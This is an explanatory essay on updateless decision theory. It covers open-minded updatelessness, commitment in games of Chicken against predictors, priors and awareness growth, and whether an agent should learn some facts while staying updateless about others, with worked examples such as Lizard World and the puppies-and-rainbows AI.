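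Paying is worth $450 on Earth, and refusing earns a reward R from the lizards. With even odds between the two worlds, the updateless agent refuses whenever R is more than $450. Making Lizard World improbable helps only if the reward is limited. If Lizard World has a 20-bit program and Earth has the remaining probability, a reward above about $472 million is enough for the agent to refuse. Seeing no lizards on Earth doesn't change the agent's policy, because it chose that policy using the weights in its prior, which its observations do not alter. An updateful agent would conclude that it was on Earth and disregard the lizards' reward.

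An updateless agent needs a broad prior to learn what world it is in, but the broader the prior, the more its actions depend on strange worlds.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, asked in the comments whether this was really a special problem. An ordinary Bayesian might start out thinking it likely that a god who never intervenes in the world will reward people after death for not eating apples. No evidence would count against this, so the Bayesian would go without apples for life. Dai suggested that a reasonable prior would give little weight to such gods, and to the lizards too.

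Demski agreed that the apple case is a problem but thought the updateless agent was much worse off. An ordinary Bayesian's hypotheses about heaven and hell come with likelihoods, so evidence can at least sometimes change their probabilities. A simplicity prior should either give such hypotheses sensible likelihoods or penalize them for being complicated. A designer can also correct the agent's estimates of value directly. None of this lowers the prior weight of Lizard World, and simplicity does not clearly rule it out, because lizards who reward conduct in many worlds don't need a program that singles out Earth. Demski considered this last point questionable. If the lizards can offer only limited utility, spreading it over many worlds leaves less to influence conduct on Earth.

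Another reader pointed out that for every world that rewards some behaviour, another may punish it, in which case the strange worlds would cancel out. Demski admitted overstating the case but still doubted that everything would cancel. Unless someone designs the prior with this problem in mind, other worlds will probably often influence the agent more than what it knows about its own.

Much depends on whether the agent should trust its prior. In the post, an imagined critic says that an updateless agent gives up the best result on Earth only when it has a good reason. Demski replies that a reason found in the prior is good only if the prior is good. The critic then suggests that anyone building an updateless machine should give it exactly our own prior, since a broader one would sacrifice our interests to worlds we don't believe in. But we aren't certain what our own prior is, or which one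 we would endorse on reflection. Wei Dai also thinks that working out what our priors should contain is an unfinished part of philosophy, though he doubts it has much to do with learning.

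## The view that the plan should be judged again by a revised prior

If no usable prior covers everything, an updateless agent will sometimes conceive of a new hypothesis after it has chosen its policy. Macé and colleagues think the agent should then ask what prior it ought to have started with, and follow the policy that is best according to that prior. They call this open-minded updatelessness. The name comes from the "open-minded Bayesianism" of Wenmackers and Romeijn, who give the example of a food inspector who thought of contamination only after she tested the dishes.

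An open-minded agent is still updateless about what it observes. In the coin game it may refuse to pay because it has thought of the second being, but never because the coin landed heads.

### The prior the agent should have had

The proposal rests on two definitions. Under the first, an agent has open-minded priors if, whenever its awareness grows, it adopts the prior it should have had at time 0 over everything it is now aware of. The revised prior therefore covers every hypothesis the agent has thought of so far, but does not reflect anything the agent has observed since time 0. The agent uses its present standards to decide which prior it should have had. In the coin game, it asks what probability it should have given the second being before the toss.

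The other definition, ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness (EA-OMU), covers how to act on such a prior. In economics, judging a choice "ex ante" means judging it from a point before anyone knows the outcome. An agent is EA-OMU up to some point in its history if, each time its awareness grew, it adopted open-minded priors and began to follow the best available policy, judged from time 0 by those priors.

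A policy is available if it agrees with everything the agent has done so far, even if it departs from what the agent had planned. Suppose the agent in the coin game thinks of the second being only after it has handed over the $100. If it now gives that being a probability of 40%, it will wish it had refused, but refusing is no longer available. If it had thought of the being just before paying, it would have kept its money, even though it had long planned to pay.

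The agent ranks policies by expected utility, which depends on how probable each outcome is if the agent follows a given policy. Decision theorists disagree about how to calculate these probabilities. Evidential decision theory treats the policy as evidence and uses ordinary conditional probabilities. Functional decision theory uses the probabilities of what would happen if the agent's decision procedure produced that policy. Macé and colleagues do not choose between these theories, so an agent can be open-minded under either one.

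### Chicken against a predictor

The worked example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor moves first, either swerving or daring (driving straight on), and Alice sees its move before choosing her own. But the predictor foresees her entire policy without error and chooses its best response to it. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if they crash. If both swerve, she gets something between 0 and −1.

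The outcome depends mostly on how Alice would respond to a dare. If she would swerve, the predictor dares and she gets −1. If she would dare back, the predictor swerves to avoid a crash, and she can then dare and get 0. Her best policy is therefore to dare no matter what she sees. But if the predictor did dare, she would get −10 by following this policy and −1 by swerving. An updateful Alice would swerve at that point, so the predictor would foresee this and dare. As in the coin game, the agent benefits from being disposed to take an action that would leave it worse off when the time comes.

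Macé and colleagues then add a "crazy" predictor, which dares whatever Alice's policy is. They count any predictor as crazy if it dares by mistake or because it wrongly expected her to swerve. A crazy predictor need not be irrational, since its preferences might make daring its best move in every case. They admit that such an opponent may be quite unlikely in Chicken, but they have in mind more realistic bargaining, for instance with an opponent committed to an unfamiliar idea of fairness.

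Suppose first that Alice has known about both types from the start, and gives the crazy one probability p. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, she gets 0 from the normal predictor and −10 from the crazy one:

(1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p.

If her policy is to swerve when she sees a dare, both types will dare and she gets −1 for certain. Swerving is better when −1 > −10p, that is, when p > 1/10.

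Now suppose that at time 0 Alice has thought only of the normal predictor. She adopts the policy of always daring and is certain that the predictor will swerve, but it dares. Macé and colleagues assume that this makes her think of the crazy type, although they note that she might instead have wondered whether her senses were deceiving her.

To represent this, they use the generalized games of Heifetz and colleagues, in which a player's history includes what she has conceived of as well as what she has seen. Alice has three possible histories:

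- h1: the predictor swerved, and she is aware only of the normal type.
- h2: the predictor dared, and she is aware only of the normal type.
- h3: the predictor dared, and she is aware of both types.

She never reaches h2, because seeing a dare always makes her think of the crazy type. But h2 is the situation she had in mind at time 0 when she resolved to dare back. She could not plan for h3, though the normal predictor, which is aware of everything, can foresee what she will do there.

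If she would dare at h3, the normal predictor swerves. She then ends up at h1 with a payoff of 0 and never thinks of the crazy type. If she would swerve at h3, the normal predictor dares, which brings her to h3, where she swerves and gets −1. The crazy predictor brings her to h3 whatever she would do there, and she gets −10 by daring or −1 by swerving.

| Alice's policy | Against the normal type | Against the crazy type | Expected utility if p = 0.2 | Expected utility if p = 0.05 |
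|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare throughout | 0 | −10 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Swerve once aware of the crazy type | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The payoffs are the same as before, so the threshold is still 1/10, but p is now the probability Alice thinks she should have given the crazy type at time 0. If p is 0.2, daring throughout is worth −2 and swerving once aware is worth −1, so she drops her original plan and swerves. If p is 0.05, daring throughout is worth −0.5 and swerving once aware is still worth −1, so she keeps to the plan, just as a closed-minded agent would.

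In the second case, a normal predictor would have foreseen that Alice was going to dare, and would have swerved. This predictor has dared, so it must be crazy, and she will certainly crash if she drives on. An updateful Alice would swerve, however small p had been. Open-minded Alice drives on because, judged from time 0, she had a 95% chance of meeting an opponent that this policy would beat. Anyone who thinks it absurd to pay $100 after the coin has landed heads will think this absurd too. The predictor's dare gave her the idea of a crazy type, but on this account she doesn't also count it as evidence about which type she faces. A later part of the debate concerns whether she can take the idea from the dare without also updating on it.

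### Deferring to a more aware self

After its awareness grows, an agent can judge what looked best in advance by the prior it had or by the prior it now thinks it should have had. If it sticks to the first prior, it defers to a less informed version of itself merely because that version came first.

In a reply to a critic in the post's comments, Clifton called the open-minded alternative an "attractive form of deference". When Alice chooses her policy at time 0, she can recognize that she has probably not thought of everything, even though she can't say what is missing. She therefore has a reason to leave the decision to a later self who will have thought of more. That later self has the same aims and still evaluates policies from time 0.

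Another reader asked what, if anything, this achieves. Jesse Clifton answered that it lets an agent do what a fully aware version of itself would have judged best in advance. When p is 0.2, for example, Alice would have planned to swerve if she had known about the crazy type from the start. Because she hadn't thought of it then, she will swerve only if she is open-minded.

Clifton also saw a benefit for agents in a commitment race, who may commit on the basis of "dumb" priors because they think it dangerous to find out more first. If they are open-minded, they can keep thinking of new possibilities without abandoning the standard that made commitment attractive. The benefit is smaller if opponents can choose which possibilities to bring to an agent's attention. In the example with p at 0.2, the normal predictor dares because Alice will then think of the crazy type and give way. Macé and colleagues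 define another version, UE-OMU, which keeps the original policy in such cases, but they prefer EA-OMU.

Philosophers had already proposed similar kinds of deference. In Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent should estimate its initial credences and carry out the plan with the highest expected utility according to them. The theory did not deal with awareness growth, but Kollin suggested reading the initial credences as the ones the agent would or should have had if it had been more aware. Clifton's later essay *Whose expected value?* discusses "reflection" principles, under which people should defer to other versions of themselves. Under the original principle, if you know your future self will hold a belief, you should adopt it now. Under Steele and Stefánsson's Awareness Reflection, you should defer to a version of yourself that has conceived of more possibilities.

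Clifton's own principle, Ideal Reflection, goes as far as possible in this direction. Under it, people should match their expectations to their best guess about what an ideal reasoner would expect, given the same evidence and a practically exhaustive set of hypotheses. Clifton considers it closely related to a "(really) open-minded" form of updatelessness, but points out that different ways of reflecting on how to choose a prior could lead to different ideal reasoners. The principle does not determine which one to follow.

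Becoming more aware can also lead an agent to a worse choice if she is still not fully aware. Suppose Alice has settled on 0.2 for the crazy type and 0.8 for the normal one, and is about to swerve. Then she thinks of bluffers, who dare at first to see whether she will give way, but swerve at the last moment if she doesn't. Against a bluffer, daring is worth 0 and swerving −1. If she decides that bluffers deserved a probability of 0.6 and scales down the other two in proportion, the crazy type falls to 0.08. Daring is now worth −0.8 and swerving −1, so she returns to her first plan. If she had stopped thinking before she considered bluffers, she would have swerved, and her original, less aware self would have chosen better by luck.

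So a more aware self is not always a better judge than a less aware one. But the argument for deference requires only that the more aware self be a better judge as far as the agent can tell, and Clifton has given a reason to think so in response to a different criticism. That criticism came from Soto (2024), who argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that open-mindedness doesn't remove the conflict between learning more and committing firmly, and is only a way to explore which partial commitments look beneficial given what we currently know.

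Clifton replied that open-minded updatelessness can itself recommend a change of policy if the agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded would do harm, such as punishment by others, and gives those reasons enough weight. If the agent knows of no such reasons, it would be arbitrary to believe that open-mindedness will do more harm than good. Before Alice thinks of bluffers, for example, she has no particular reason to expect that her next idea will favour daring, so her present judgement is her best guide to what a fully aware self would choose.

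### Whether a revocable commitment gives up value

Clifton was replying to a forum user called Dagon, who thought that the proposal missed the point of committing. In the usual version of Chicken, any way of revoking a commitment directly gives up value. If Alice is sure enough that she is moving first against a rational opponent (Dagon put the odds at more than 1,000 to 1), she should commit to daring. Being able to back out can only hurt her, because she will prefer to swerve if her opponent commits in the meantime. This is wrong only if the opponent might be irrational, and Dagon called adding that possibility a "HUGE change in the setup".

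Clifton answered that the open-minded agent does not give up expected value in the relevant sense, because it takes the course that would have been best by the prior it now believes it should have had. The agent does become vulnerable to exploitation, so it loses to some opponents with some probability. A good theory should cover irrational opponents in any case.

Under Alice's original prior, daring is worth 0 and swerving −1, so the freedom to swerve is worth nothing to her and may lose her 1. Under a revised prior with p at 0.2, swerving leaves her 1 worse off against the normal type, which she meets 80% of the time, and 9 better off against the crazy type, which she meets 20% of the time. On average she gains 1 by swerving (1.8 − 0.8). Dagon is therefore right that revoking the commitment loses value under the prior on which Alice made it, and Clifton is right that it gains value under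 the revised one. They disagree about which prior to use, and the deference argument is about that question.

Dagon also denied that Alice needs a special rule for changing her mind. If she knows her model is imperfect, she should be somewhat conservative from the start, which amounts to having different but equally definite probabilities. Clifton agreed that she can and should include a catch-all, and that it might stop her from committing to dare. But the catch-all doesn't settle what she should do once the crazy predictor has occurred to her as a specific hypothesis. She can then judge her policy from her less aware perspective or her more aware one, and the two judgments sometimes differ.

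A further objection appealed to a theorem of probability that forum users call conservation of expected evidence. A rational agent can't expect evidence to raise its credence in a hypothesis on average. Dagon argued that if Alice expects to find crazy opponents more likely later, she should find them more likely already. Clifton replied that Alice has no such expectation, because she isn't aware of crazy opponents at the beginning of the game. She may expect her awareness to grow in some way, but that doesn't commit her to expecting a higher or lower value for any policy.

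The exchange ended without agreement. Near the end, Dagon said that the model lacked the actual distribution of normal and crazy opponents, and that a "crazy" opponent could just as well be a normal one who had committed first. The first point deserves more attention. Suppose Alice revises her prior to 0.2 when only 1% of predictors are really crazy. Her new policy will earn −1 each time, while daring throughout would have earned −0.1 on average. Clifton's reply holds by Alice's own beliefs, but whether open-mindedness actually makes her better off depends on how accurate her revised prior is.

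### What the proposal leaves open

Macé and colleagues do not say how to arrive at the revised prior. They assume the agent already has a method for setting priors, which they think would ideally be a set of principles that could assign a prior to any awareness state. The agent would apply these principles afresh whenever its awareness grew. If Alice follows the principle of indifference, for example, she gives each type of predictor a probability of 1/2 as soon as she has thought of both. Daring is then worth −5, so she swerves. The authors call this example unrealistic. A more careful Alice might ask what evolutionary processes could have produced her opponent, and how often they would produce one that likes crashing. Macé and colleagues also concede that applying general principles to every awareness state would often take too much computation.

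An agent may also change its mind about the principles. Alice might follow indifference and then decide, on reflection, that it was a bad way to assess opponents and that 0.05 would have been more sensible. She has thought of no new type of predictor, but her best policy has changed from swerving to daring. Clifton has since said that the original idea allowed for both revisions that come from noticing new possibilities and revisions that come from "philosophy". The 2023 post works out only the first kind, and says there may be no reasonable principles for the agent to discover. Usage has since become looser. LessWrong's page on open-minded updatelessness, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes it as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

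Mathematical claims raise another problem. Soto considers a version of the coin game that replaces the coin toss with whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. Suppose an agent first thinks of this question at the moment it learns the answer. Under open-mindedness, it must ignore the answer and act on the credence it should have had beforehand. For one digit of pi, 1/2 seems reasonable. But nobody has a satisfactory general method for assigning probabilities to claims that a perfect reasoner could settle by calculation. Clifton accepts that this is a problem, though one for every decision theory that relies on such probabilities. One commenter on the 2023 post thought researchers should tackle these questions about priors first, because too much else depends on them.

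Macé and colleagues also ask whether an agent should be open-minded about its values. Alice might never have considered that she cares what happens to the other driver until she saw the car coming. She could judge her policy by the payoffs she had in mind at time 0, or by the ones she now thinks she should have had in mind. The definition of open-minded priors covers only probabilities, so it doesn't settle which payoffs she should use. The deference argument is also harder to apply, because Alice at time 0 might not want to leave the decision to a later self with different values.

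An open-minded agent may also decide to bind itself permanently to its current policy. Macé and colleagues think it would want to do this only if at least one of three conditions holds. Staying open-minded might require more computation than following a fixed policy. The agent might fear that staying open-minded would lead it to beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse. Or other agents might respond differently to an open-minded agent than to one with a fixed policy, for instance because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment. To judge whether any of these conditions holds, the agent would need beliefs about what it will believe after its awareness has grown, and the 2023 framework cannot represent such beliefs.

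## The view that the original commitment should stand

A closed-minded updateless agent keeps the policy it chose at time 0, whatever it thinks of later. Macé and colleagues describe this approach mainly to reject it, calling it "clearly undesirable" if the prior leaves out something important. That seems right for an agent whose policy affects nobody else. It is less obvious when others are deciding how to treat the agent, because they may give way to an agent that will not change its policy.

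### A plan that no new idea can change

An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plans it makes. The updateful agent in the coin game is not, because it favours paying at first but not once the coin lands heads. Updatelessness removes this inconsistency, but open-mindedness reintroduces a version of it. Alice, the driver in the game of Chicken, can resolve to dare and then swerve because she has thought of a new kind of opponent, whereas a closed-minded Alice would carry out her original resolution.

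Dagon, a critic who debated the proposal with Clifton, pointed out that a player can rationally make a commitment and later regret it, without having had any reason at the time not to make it. The driver who throws out her steering wheel does so because she might otherwise want to use it. One reader who approved of open-mindedness summarized it as "you don't actually get to commit your future-self to things", and a defender of closed-mindedness would object to it for that very reason.

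Being closed-minded helps because of how others respond. The normal predictor swerves for a closed-minded Alice, so she crashes only into crazy predictors, and no opponent can change what she does by giving her new ideas.

Consistency alone is a weaker argument. Vierø's model of decisions over long periods requires only forward-looking consistency. At any moment the agent expects to follow her plan, as far as she can describe it. After a discovery she may change course, but she still thinks the old plan was right for someone with the awareness she had then. This doesn't contradict her earlier judgement, which covered fewer possibilities. If this is all the consistency one can reasonably ask for, the case for closed-mindedness has to rest on its effect on other agents.

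### Where the plan runs out

An agent can stick to a plan only if the plan still applies. Macé and colleagues point out that it might discover a rule that makes its planned action impossible. For example, a chess player might plan to castle, a move of the king and a rook together, if her opponent puts her in check. He gives check and then tells her that the rules forbid castling out of check, so she can't make the move she planned.

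A plan may also fail to cover the situation that comes up. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, study the kind of game with several trees that Macé and colleagues use for Alice. A less aware player's tree differs from the full one only in lacking branches, so she can make every move she has in mind, and the castling problem cannot arise. But her plan can only be what they call a partial strategy, which doesn't cover situations outside her own tree. *Self-confirming Games* (2017) introduces partial strategies for the same reason.

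Suppose the predictor stops its car in the middle of the road and offers to toss a coin instead of swerving or daring. Alice's plan has no entry for this. It had no entry for the crazy predictor either, and closed-minded Alice deals with that gap by acting as though the crazy type had never occurred to her. She treats the new situation as the old one it most resembles. This is much harder with the stopped car, because it's no longer coming at her, as in a swerve, but it's still in her way, as in a dare.

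Macé and colleagues don't think these gaps are very serious, and suggest two repairs. One is to follow the nearest well-defined policy "on some metric", but the choice of metric matters a great deal. The legal move that looks most like castling is to slide the king one square towards the rook, but a king that has moved can never castle. If the plan was meant to get the king to safety behind its pawns, the nearest move may be to block the check with another piece and castle on the next turn. The player can't choose between these moves by comparing their expected utility under her old prior, because that prior covers only games in which castling out of check is legal. She would have needed to choose a metric at time 0, before she knew what sort of gap it would have to fill.

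The other repair is to be open-minded wherever the plan is undefined. This gives an answer in every case, including the stopped car, but it requires everything that an open-minded agent needs, above all a method for setting a new prior. It also produces some odd behaviour. The chess player reconsiders if she learns that castling is forbidden, but she still castles if she learns of a trap in which castling is legal and loses her queen. The trap may be the better reason to reconsider, but she ignores it because her plan is still possible.

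The nearest-policy rule works well enough for situations that differ only slightly from those in the plan, but open-mindedness in undefined cases seems the better repair for situations unlike anything in it. With either repair, the agent is less predictable than the simple description of closed-mindedness suggests, because others can rely on it to follow its plan only in situations it foresaw or ones that obviously resemble them.

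### What others need to know

A commitment influences other agents only if they believe it. To rely on a closed-minded agent's commitment, another agent must know the policy and that its owner will not change it. If the commitment comes from an open-minded agent, the other agent must also judge which new possibilities might occur to the open-minded agent before it acts, what prior probability it would give them, and whether its best policy would then be different. The first of these judgements is the hardest, because an observer can consider only possibilities it has thought of itself. Macé and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the predictor is always fully aware.

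A revocable commitment can still deter some opponents. Suppose Alice meets an ordinary opponent whose payoffs mirror hers and who can't predict her perfectly. It believes she will drive on unless a new idea makes her back down, which it thinks will happen with probability r. If it swerves, it loses 1. If it dares, it loses 10 if she drives on and nothing if she backs down, so its expected loss is 10 × (1 − r). Daring is therefore better only if r is above 90%. Even a commitment she will probably abandon can deter this opponent, because a crash is ten times as bad as giving way. If a crash were only twice as bad, the opponent would dare once r passed 50%. A perfect predictor already knows whether she will back down, so uncertainty doesn't deter it.

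Alice can reduce r without becoming closed-minded if she says in advance what would count as a reason to reconsider. She can describe a kind of possibility without having thought of every case. For instance, she might commit to daring unless she discovers that the other car can't turn. This would cover a jammed steering wheel or an unconscious driver, even if she had never imagined either. Her opponent then only has to estimate how likely she is to believe that the other car can't turn, rather than guess at everything she might think of. If that lowers its estimate of r from 95% to 30%, it will swerve instead of daring.

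However, Alice will also drive on in cases she would have wanted to exempt, such as when her opponent's steering works but he likes crashing. Broader grounds for revision would cover more of these cases but deter opponents less. It also matters whether the opponent can verify the grounds. Both drivers can in principle check whether a car is able to turn, but if Alice reserves the right to reconsider whenever she "thinks it likely" that her opponent is crazy, the opponent would again have to guess her prior. UE-OMU has an exception in the opposite direction, for revisions that would make the agent exploitable, but an observer would likewise have to know the agent's revised prior to tell when it applied.

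### Why an open-minded agent might bind itself

An open-minded agent can also decide at some point to be closed-minded from then on. Macé and colleagues require at least one of their three conditions to hold (the demands of computation, the agent's fear of its later beliefs or preferences, or a different response from others), but none is automatically a sufficient reason for the agent to bind itself.

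Binding could avoid a lot of computation. Alice has two possible actions in each of three situations, so she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. An agent with 20 such situations has about a million, and each additional situation doubles the number. Each time the agent revises its prior, it may have to rank them all again. A fixed policy needs no further ranking as long as it remains defined. But this justifies binding only if the reduction in computation is worth more than the revisions the agent forgoes, and the agent might do better to reconsider less often instead.

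The condition about how others respond is narrow. Binding helps when others can't work out what an open-minded agent would do, but not when they can predict Alice perfectly. A perfect predictor reacts only to what she would do, and open-minded Alice already allows for this when she ranks her policies. If her revised prior favours daring, she dares without being bound, and if it favours swerving, she doesn't want to bind herself to dare.

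Suppose Alice thinks there is a 0.05 probability that her opponent is crazy, which is low enough that she would be willing to dare, but ordinary opponents wrongly think there's a 95% chance that she would back down. They will all dare, and the best she can do is swerve and get −1. If she visibly bound herself to dare, the ordinary ones would swerve and her expected utility would be −0.5. She therefore gains by binding herself even though she doesn't disagree with her own future judgement. An agent that binds itself at this stage also has an advantage over one that was closed-minded from time 0, because it can first think about what might go wrong. In a commitment race, though, it may not feel able to wait.

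The remaining condition, the agent's fear of what it might come to believe or want, depends on whether the agent should trust its more aware future self.

### Planning for ideas one hasn't had

In the games that Foo and Schipper study, a player never expects her view of the game to go beyond her present one, even if that view "is about to be shattered as the game evolves". Real planners often realize that their view may change. Steele and Stefánsson discuss solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it at anywhere near the necessary scale, and a sensible policymaker would expect side effects that she can't yet describe.

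They suggest that she add a "subjective catch-all" to the contingencies she can describe. It stands for a broad class of possibilities that she suspects she's missing and may later be able to spell out, not for everything she is unaware of. She might reject the scheme because of the catch-all even if she thinks it is better than doing nothing in every contingency she can describe. Suppose she gives the catch-all a credence of 0.1 and thinks the scheme would be worth 10 more than doing nothing if the catch-all is false. She should reject the scheme if she expects it to be worse than doing nothing by more than 90 when the catch-all is true. To judge this, she can look at how the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies turned out.

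Steele and Stefánsson don't consider this reasoning exotic. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without picturing a flock of swooping magpies. The cyclist leaves out such details because they don't matter to her choice, whereas the policymaker doesn't have them.

A closed-minded agent can and should also use a catch-all, which answers part of the complaint that such agents are reckless. But as Clifton told Dagon, a catch-all doesn't determine how the agent should treat a particular discovery. Vierø concludes that an agent who knows her awareness may grow can't design a complete plan that is sure to remain the best.

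On trusting one's later self, Steele and Stefánsson state their principle of Awareness Reflection precisely: if the only change will be that you become more aware, your credence in a proposition now should equal the credence you expect to have then. In their example, someone deciding whether to go to the beach has a credence of 0.4 in sunshine, 0.4 in cloud, and 0.2 in some kind of weather she hasn't thought of, which is in fact mist. She can expect her credences to change a lot. For example, she could think her credence in sunshine is equally likely to become 0.6 or 0.2, since these average 0.4.

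She shouldn't expect her credence to change in a particular direction. If she were sure that her credence in sunshine would fall to 0.3, a bookmaker could sell her, for 40 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it is sunny, and buy it back for 30 cents after her awareness had grown. She would lose 10 cents whatever the weather. The full argument adds side bets for when she isn't sure what her later credence will be. It also assumes that she can already assign probabilities to her possible later credences, which she often can't.

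Steele and Stefánsson extend the idea to preferences. Suppose she wants to go to the beach but predicts that she will want to stay at home once she has thought of the missing kind of weather. She should then be willing to pay something now to prevent herself from staying at home later. This looks irrational, because she would be paying to act on less understanding instead of more. They contrast her with a man who has a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights of raising toddlers, because he expects to be tempted to have another child. He is better informed now than he will be later, so it can make sense for him to restrict his later choices.

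Steele and Stefánsson also make an exception for "epistemic interferences", such as mind-altering drugs, and for experiences that change a person's fundamental values. An open-minded agent that expects either has a good reason to bind itself against its later beliefs or preferences. The prospect of thinking of something new is not enough by itself. Expecting the later self to disagree is not enough either, because Steele and Stefánsson find no general way to tell from a change of credence alone whether something has interfered with the agent's reasoning.

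Their argument doesn't rule out binding oneself to influence how other people react. It applies only when nothing changes except awareness, as in the beach example, where the weather will be the same whether or not she has bound herself to go. Alice's ordinary opponents, however, swerve if they see that she has bound herself and dare otherwise. She could trust her later self completely and still reasonably give up as much as 0.5 to bind herself, because that is how much she gains by convincing them.

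## The view that an agent should learn some facts and stay updateless about others

Macé and colleagues describe an open-minded agent that revises its prior when it thinks of something new, but never because of what it has seen happen. On Demski's broader reading of open-mindedness, the agent is still finding out which prior is correct, so it may learn from some observations and stay updateless about others. Separating the facts it should learn from those it should stay updateless about is hard, and Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning, doubts that any general rule can do it.

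### One coin, a payment every week

In the coin game described so far, the being asks for money only once. In Demski's version, it tosses one coin, which lands heads, and then asks the agent for $100 every week forever. If the coin had landed tails, the being would have worked out in which weeks the agent would have handed over the money after heads, and paid the agent $10,000 for each of those weeks.

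Judged from time 0, each payment is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. This value is the same every week, so an updateless agent keeps paying. Demski assumes that the agent can afford to and that each dollar matters as much as the last. After a hundred weeks, the agent has paid $10,000, and it would have received a million dollars if the coin had landed tails.

Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay at first would feel foolish by then. It matters that the coin toss is always the same one. If the being tossed a new coin every week, an agent that always paid would pay about $5,000 over a hundred weeks and receive about $500,000.

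Wei Dai, however, thought paying forever was fine, and another reader compared the game to a single visit in which the being asks for a recurring payment. Demski later admitted that the example persuades only people who already half agree, and that Lizard World is a better example.

The example is part of a complaint about how people test decision theories. They describe a game with a fair coin and an honest being, then give the agent a prior that already assumes both. A real agent would have to learn these facts, perhaps from the being's long record of keeping its word. It would therefore need the kind of broad prior that lets Lizard World affect its choice.

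### Making sure that the agent learns

Demski proposes two conditions. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be P₀ conditionalized on everything the agent observes up to week n. An updateless agent always chooses by P₀, while an updateful agent chooses by Pₙ in week n.

Under Eventual Learning, the agent chooses its policy in week t as an updateless agent with the prior P_f(t) would. f(t) can lag behind t, but it must grow without bound. If f(t) lags by a year, an agent that sees the coin land heads in week 1 treats the toss as undecided for 52 weeks and pays $5,200 in total. In week 53 the prior it uses includes the result, so it stops paying. If the being tosses a new coin every week, the same agent always pays, because it has not yet updated on the latest toss.

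Learning-UDT (UDT stands for updateless decision theory) requires that for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to Pₙ. Because n can be 0, the agent's decisions must eventually be best according to the original prior as well as the later ones. This is impossible in the repeated game, where paying is always best according to P₀ and refusing is always best according to P₁. Learning-UDT therefore restricts which priors an updateless agent may have. Under these priors, what happens in one branch (one way the coin could have landed) must not depend forever on what the agent does in another.

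The imagined critic in Demski's post objects to both approaches. The critic argues that an agent that eventually updates is dynamically inconsistent, because at time 0 it would prefer to modify itself to pay forever. The critic also argues that an agent whose prior limits the links between branches is deluded unless those links really are limited.

On the first point, Demski replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would want to stay as it is. One commenter thinks it probably wouldn't, because its decision to program itself and its later decision to act may be correlated with different things. For example, a human deciding how to program an AI probably resembles other humans, while the superintelligence that acts a thousand years later probably resembles other superintelligences. Demski answers that a proof would have to assume that others react only to an agent's policy, not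 to how the agent arrived at it.

Demski concedes that reality may contain endless links between branches. But theorists who study how agents learn by exploring often assume that the world contains no deadly traps, and assuming a limited number of links might be similar. Besides, an agent with finite computing power can believe in only finitely many links at a time.

Eventual Learning doesn't specify how long an agent may wait before updating. A fully updateful agent satisfies it, and so does an agent that lags by a thousand years. Demski has a slow rate of updating in mind, and does not firmly endorse the condition as a requirement of rationality.

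### Which prior is correct

Demski also imagines people who want to give a superintelligent updateless AI their own prior, but have only narrowed it down to two candidates. The AI could find out which one is right. But if it is updateless about the question, it will follow the policy that is best on average across both, which might be catastrophic according to the right one. The builders would want it to learn the answer. Demski thinks we should treat our own uncertainty about our prior the same way.

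"Correct" can't just mean accurate. The most accurate prior for the coin game gives heads a probability of 1, since the coin did land heads, and an agent with that prior would never pay. Demski suggests instead that a toss counts as fair if it fits naturally into a series of tosses that come up heads about half the time and have no pattern the agent could exploit. By this standard, an agent can learn from the being's record what game it is playing and still be updateless about the toss.

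The argument about the correct prior divides facts by kind, which is more attractive than Eventual Learning's division by age. Under Eventual Learning, the agent eventually updates on the toss as well, but the argument about the correct prior gives no reason why a toss that was fair last year should no longer be fair.

The forum user cousin_it questioned whether an updateless machine needs any special provision for learning. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation would show which is which. The best policy, judged from time 0, is to do the calculation and open the right envelope, or to leave both closed if there isn't time. The machine can follow this policy without revising its prior. Demski replied with an example in which learning does fail, and later built a full proposal around that example in *Geometric UDT* (2025).

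### Puppies and rainbows

An AI is about to fill the universe with something. It knows that people value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and it will observe which within three seconds of starting up. Filling the universe with rainbows has a utility of 100 if people value rainbows. Filling it with puppies has a utility of 90 if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Making the wrong thing has a utility of 0.

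Suppose first that each hypothesis about human values assigns value only to outcomes in the world where it is true. Making whatever people turn out to value is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. An updateless AI therefore does what people want, just as the machine with the envelopes opens the right envelope.

Now suppose that, under each hypothesis, people care equally about both worlds. If they value puppies, they also want puppies in the world where people value rainbows. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a name coined by another forum user, Diffractor. Always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100. Making what people value in each world is still worth 95, because it satisfies each hypothesis's values in only one of the two worlds. So the updateless AI makes rainbows even after it has seen that people value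 puppies.

| Policy | Each hypothesis cares about its own world | Each cares equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

cousin_it asked how a hypothesis of this kind could make sense. With the envelopes, it would be like saying that the left one contains $100 even in the world where the right one does. It is less strange for values. Someone who hates cruelty may well want it not to happen even in a world where she grew up not minding it. On Demski's account, one world need only contain facts about the other, such as the results of a detailed simulation. The AI's designers could give all such hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski thinks that human values may really be like this.

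### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski solves this by having the hypotheses bargain. The 2024 post had already applied this to the coin game, following a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor. The agent has $500, and the being will ask for $100 five times, all on the same toss. For each payment the agent would make on heads, it would receive $10,000 on tails.

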